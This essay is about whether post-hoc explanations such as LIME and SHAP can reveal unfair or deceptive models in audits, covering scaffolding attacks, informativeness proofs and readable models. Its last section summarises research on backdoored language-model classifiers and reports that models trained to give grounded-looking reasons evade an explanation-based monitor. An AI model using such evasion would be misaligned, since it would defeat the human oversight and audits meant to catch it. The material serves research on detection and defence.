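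AXE could also miss a moderate bias. Suppose a lender accepts 60% of men and 45% of women, with equal numbers of each. Guessing "accept" for men and "refuse" for women would be right 57.5% of the time. If repayments predicted 85% of the outputs, an explanation that left out gender would score much better, despite the gap of 15 percentage points in acceptance rates. An auditor who compared those rates would find the gap immediately. The models in the experiment each used a single feature, which made the true explanation unusually easy to recognise.

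### What one explanation rules out

All these defences assume that an honest explanation would tell the auditor something about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026, revised 30 November) examines when that is true, treating an explanation as a way of ruling out possibilities.

An auditor starts with the set of all models that the company might be using. After seeing the output for one applicant, the auditor can discard every model that would have given a different output, and after seeing the explanation, every model that would have received a different explanation. The explanation is informative if, for a random sample of other applicants, there is some chance that it rules out a pattern of outputs that was possible before the auditor saw it. This is a very low bar, since ruling out one pattern is enough.

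SHAP doesn't meet this standard for decision trees of unlimited depth. (A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions, and its depth is the length of the longest series.) This is because an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for records that share at least one value with the applicant. If every feature is a precise measurement, such as income to many decimal places, no other real applicant shares any of this applicant's values. A deep enough tree can then put each of the other applicants in a tiny region of its own and give them any outputs without changing the explanation.

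SHAP fails even for additive models built from such trees, although its values for these models are exactly each feature's contribution relative to the average. So an explanation can be perfectly faithful for one applicant and still give no information about the next. Collecting any finite number of further explanations doesn't help.

The results are more favourable for simple models. SHAP is informative for trees with any fixed limit on depth. For example, a tree of depth 3 has at most eight different outputs, so fixing some of them restricts the others. Gradients are informative if there is a limit on how quickly they can change from one input to another, but not otherwise.

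Whether this applies to a real audit depends on three assumptions. One is that the model could be arbitrarily complicated. Most companies' models aren't, but an auditor with black-box access doesn't know how complicated the model can be, and a company that wanted to hide something could add a few branches to its decision tree.

Another assumption is that the features are continuous, which is false for gender and for many other columns in a lender's data. About half of all applicants share any given applicant's gender, so the argument about unshared values fails. For models that are constant on the cells of a grid, which include all models with only yes-or-no features, the paper proves that SHAP is informative if real data can fall in every cell. But it may provide little information. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 1,048,576 possible records, and one SHAP explanation supplies at most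 20 equations about the model's outputs for them. If real data lie only on the diagonal of the grid, as in the hospital example, the paper shows that SHAP can again be uninformative, because the model's outputs on impossible records can produce any explanation.

The definition also counts only what an auditor can rule out with certainty. In practice, auditors work with probabilities, and a hundred similar explanations may give them good reason to think one kind of model more likely than another. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic reasoning to future research. They accept that explanations are useful for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

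### Fair and unfair models with the same explanations

Popoola and Sheppard claim more broadly that "post-hoc explanation methods are structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness", meaning that these methods cannot certify that a model evaluates people from different groups in the same way. They consider an unfair model that, as in a scaffolding attack, is disguised to return the same outputs as a fair model on the auditor's queries. An explainer that uses only inputs and outputs must then produce the same explanations for both models.

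This construction works only if the company can separate the auditor's queries from real applications. LIME and SHAP both include the applicant's unaltered record among their queries, and the disguised model can't give two different answers to it unless the company knows who is asking. If the fair and unfair models disagree about that applicant, some difference will remain. The company can separate the queries when it recognises the auditor, which Godinot and colleagues consider easy in typical regulatory audits, but it can do so only partly when it must rely on detecting odd records.

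Another problem with the formal statement is that it defines fairness as a property of the explanations. It requires that people who are alike in every relevant way receive the same distribution of explanations, whatever their group. By that definition, two models that give identical explanations for every person are either both fair or both unfair. But the argument works only if "unfair" refers to how the model reaches its decisions.

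Popoola and Sheppard also describe a passed audit as a lower bound on fairness. It must be an upper bound, because a deceived audit makes a model look fairer than it is.

With these corrections, the argument supports the narrower conclusion that an auditor can't use explanations based on artificial queries to certify that a model is fair without some other assurance that the model applies the same rule to those queries as to real people.

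### When the company chooses the explanation

A company may not need to tamper with its model at all. Bordt and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, consider explanations between parties with opposed interests, such as a lender that must justify a refusal and an applicant who wants to challenge it. As Günther and colleagues summarise this work, explainers contradict each other and depend on their settings, and their explanations don't serve their purpose in many legal contexts. (Two of its authors also worked on the 2026 paper.)

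Rawal and colleagues give an example of such a contradiction. They used four methods to explain one prediction that a patient had diabetes. SHAP gave body mass index a negative attribution, meaning that it counted against the diagnosis, while LIME and Integrated Gradients gave it a positive one. Plain gradients ranked a score for family history highest. A company could compute all four explanations honestly and publish whichever suited it.

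This objection assumes that the company chooses the explainer. That is realistic for the notices that lenders send to rejected applicants, but in Carmichael and Scheirer's scenario the auditor chooses. A regulator could remove much of the company's freedom by fixing the explainer, its settings and the reference data in advance. The company would still control the model, and Günther and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues on developing models whose explanations are always harmless.

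### Access, proofs and readable models

One defence is to give auditors more than black-box access. An auditor with a copy of the model can run it privately, so the company can't change the answers when it suspects an audit. The auditor can also look for a detector that switches between two rules. Such a detector is easy to find if it is a line in a program, but much harder to find if the company has trained a single neural network to behave in both ways.

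The copy also has to be the model the company actually uses. An auditor can check this by rerunning past decisions on it. If the company had made 5% of its decisions in some other way that gave different answers, the chance that 100 randomly chosen decisions would all match would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. This check only works if the records are genuine.

Companies often object that sharing a model would reveal trade secrets, but cryptography can let them prove what the model computed without revealing its weights. The company first publishes a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that fixes the weights. For each decision, it can then supply a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify that a stated computation on those weights gave a stated result. If the proofs cover both decisions and explanations, the company can't use one model for customers and another for the auditor, invent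 an explanation, or change the explainer's settings afterwards.

Such a proof doesn't stop a scaffolding attack, however. The detector and both rules are part of the committed model, and LIME or SHAP gives race a low attribution when it runs on that model. The proof would therefore confirm that the company computed the explanation correctly, even though the explanation is misleading. Proofs also take far more computation than the original calculation, which is a problem for explainers that need thousands of queries per decision.

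The other reply, from Rudin, is to use models that people can read. A scorecard, for example, adds points for a few features and compares the total with a threshold, so an auditor can see whether race or an obvious substitute for it earns points. The auditor can also recalculate any decision by hand, and a single mismatch proves that the company used something else. Lakkaraju and Bastani's law students mostly rejected the biased model when they could read its actual rules.

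Popoola and Sheppard compare types of model against five requirements for fair explanations, such as treating similar people alike and making it equally hard for each group to act on an explanation. They judge, from what the designs allow rather than from measurements, that scorecards and concept bottleneck models can fully meet four of the five, whereas LIME and SHAP can't fully meet any. A concept bottleneck model still needs a network to detect each concept, and that network is as hard to interpret as any other. An explanation built into a model can also mislead people about which part of an image the model used, as with prototype networks.

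The case for readable models is therefore strongest when the data is a table with a modest number of meaningful columns, as in much of lending and criminal justice. Nobody can write a useful scorecard over the pixels of a photograph or scan.

Günther and colleagues' results suggest a compromise in which the company keeps a more complicated model but guarantees a limit on its complexity, so that SHAP becomes informative. The auditor would need a way to verify the guarantee, and the limit would have to be fairly strict to be very useful. A tree of depth 3 is small enough to understand without SHAP, while a tree of depth 20 can have more than a million endpoints.

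### Asking a language model for its reasons

A language model used as a classifier can give its reasons in words, which auditors can also examine. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, tested whether those reasons can expose a backdoor. An attacker creates a backdoor by training the model on tampered examples, so that a hidden trigger in the text makes it return a label the attacker chose. Without the trigger, the model works normally.

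Their method, Groundedness Drift, prompts the model for a label and a short summary of its reasons, then measures how much of the summary comes from the text. The score is one minus the larger of two numbers: the share of the summary's meaningful words that also occur in the text, and the summary's similarity to the closest clause in the text. If six of eight meaningful words occur in the text and the similarity is below 0.75, the score is 0.25. The auditor first scores 256 clean examples, then sends any later input with an unusually high score to a human reviewer.

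The experiments, published in August 2026, used two small open models from 2023 and 2024, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with five datasets and four kinds of trigger. Without the audit, the triggers worked at least 98.7% of the time. With it, in 37 of the 40 combinations of model, dataset and trigger, fewer than 2% of triggered inputs both got the attacker's label and escaped review, but in the worst combination 50% did. At most 3.7% of clean inputs went to review unnecessarily.

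The attackers in those experiments hadn't tried to control the explanations. When Liu and Zou also trained Qwen2.5-7B to give reasons that looked grounded in the text, 69% to 92% of triggered inputs on a set of news articles escaped detection, even with the threshold set to flag 10% of clean inputs. That range fell to 46% to 63% with a check that needs more computation, in which the model is prompted to quote its evidence and then tested on whether the quotation alone leads to the same label.

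Liu and Zou conclude that explanations are "useful traces, not certificates". A summary that doesn't match the text is a good reason for a person to review the case, but a matching summary may still have had no influence on the label, and the quotation can contain the attacker's trigger. The check that needs more computation also relies on the compromised model to judge its own evidence, so they recommend human oversight or an independent verifier when an attacker may have trained the explanations too.
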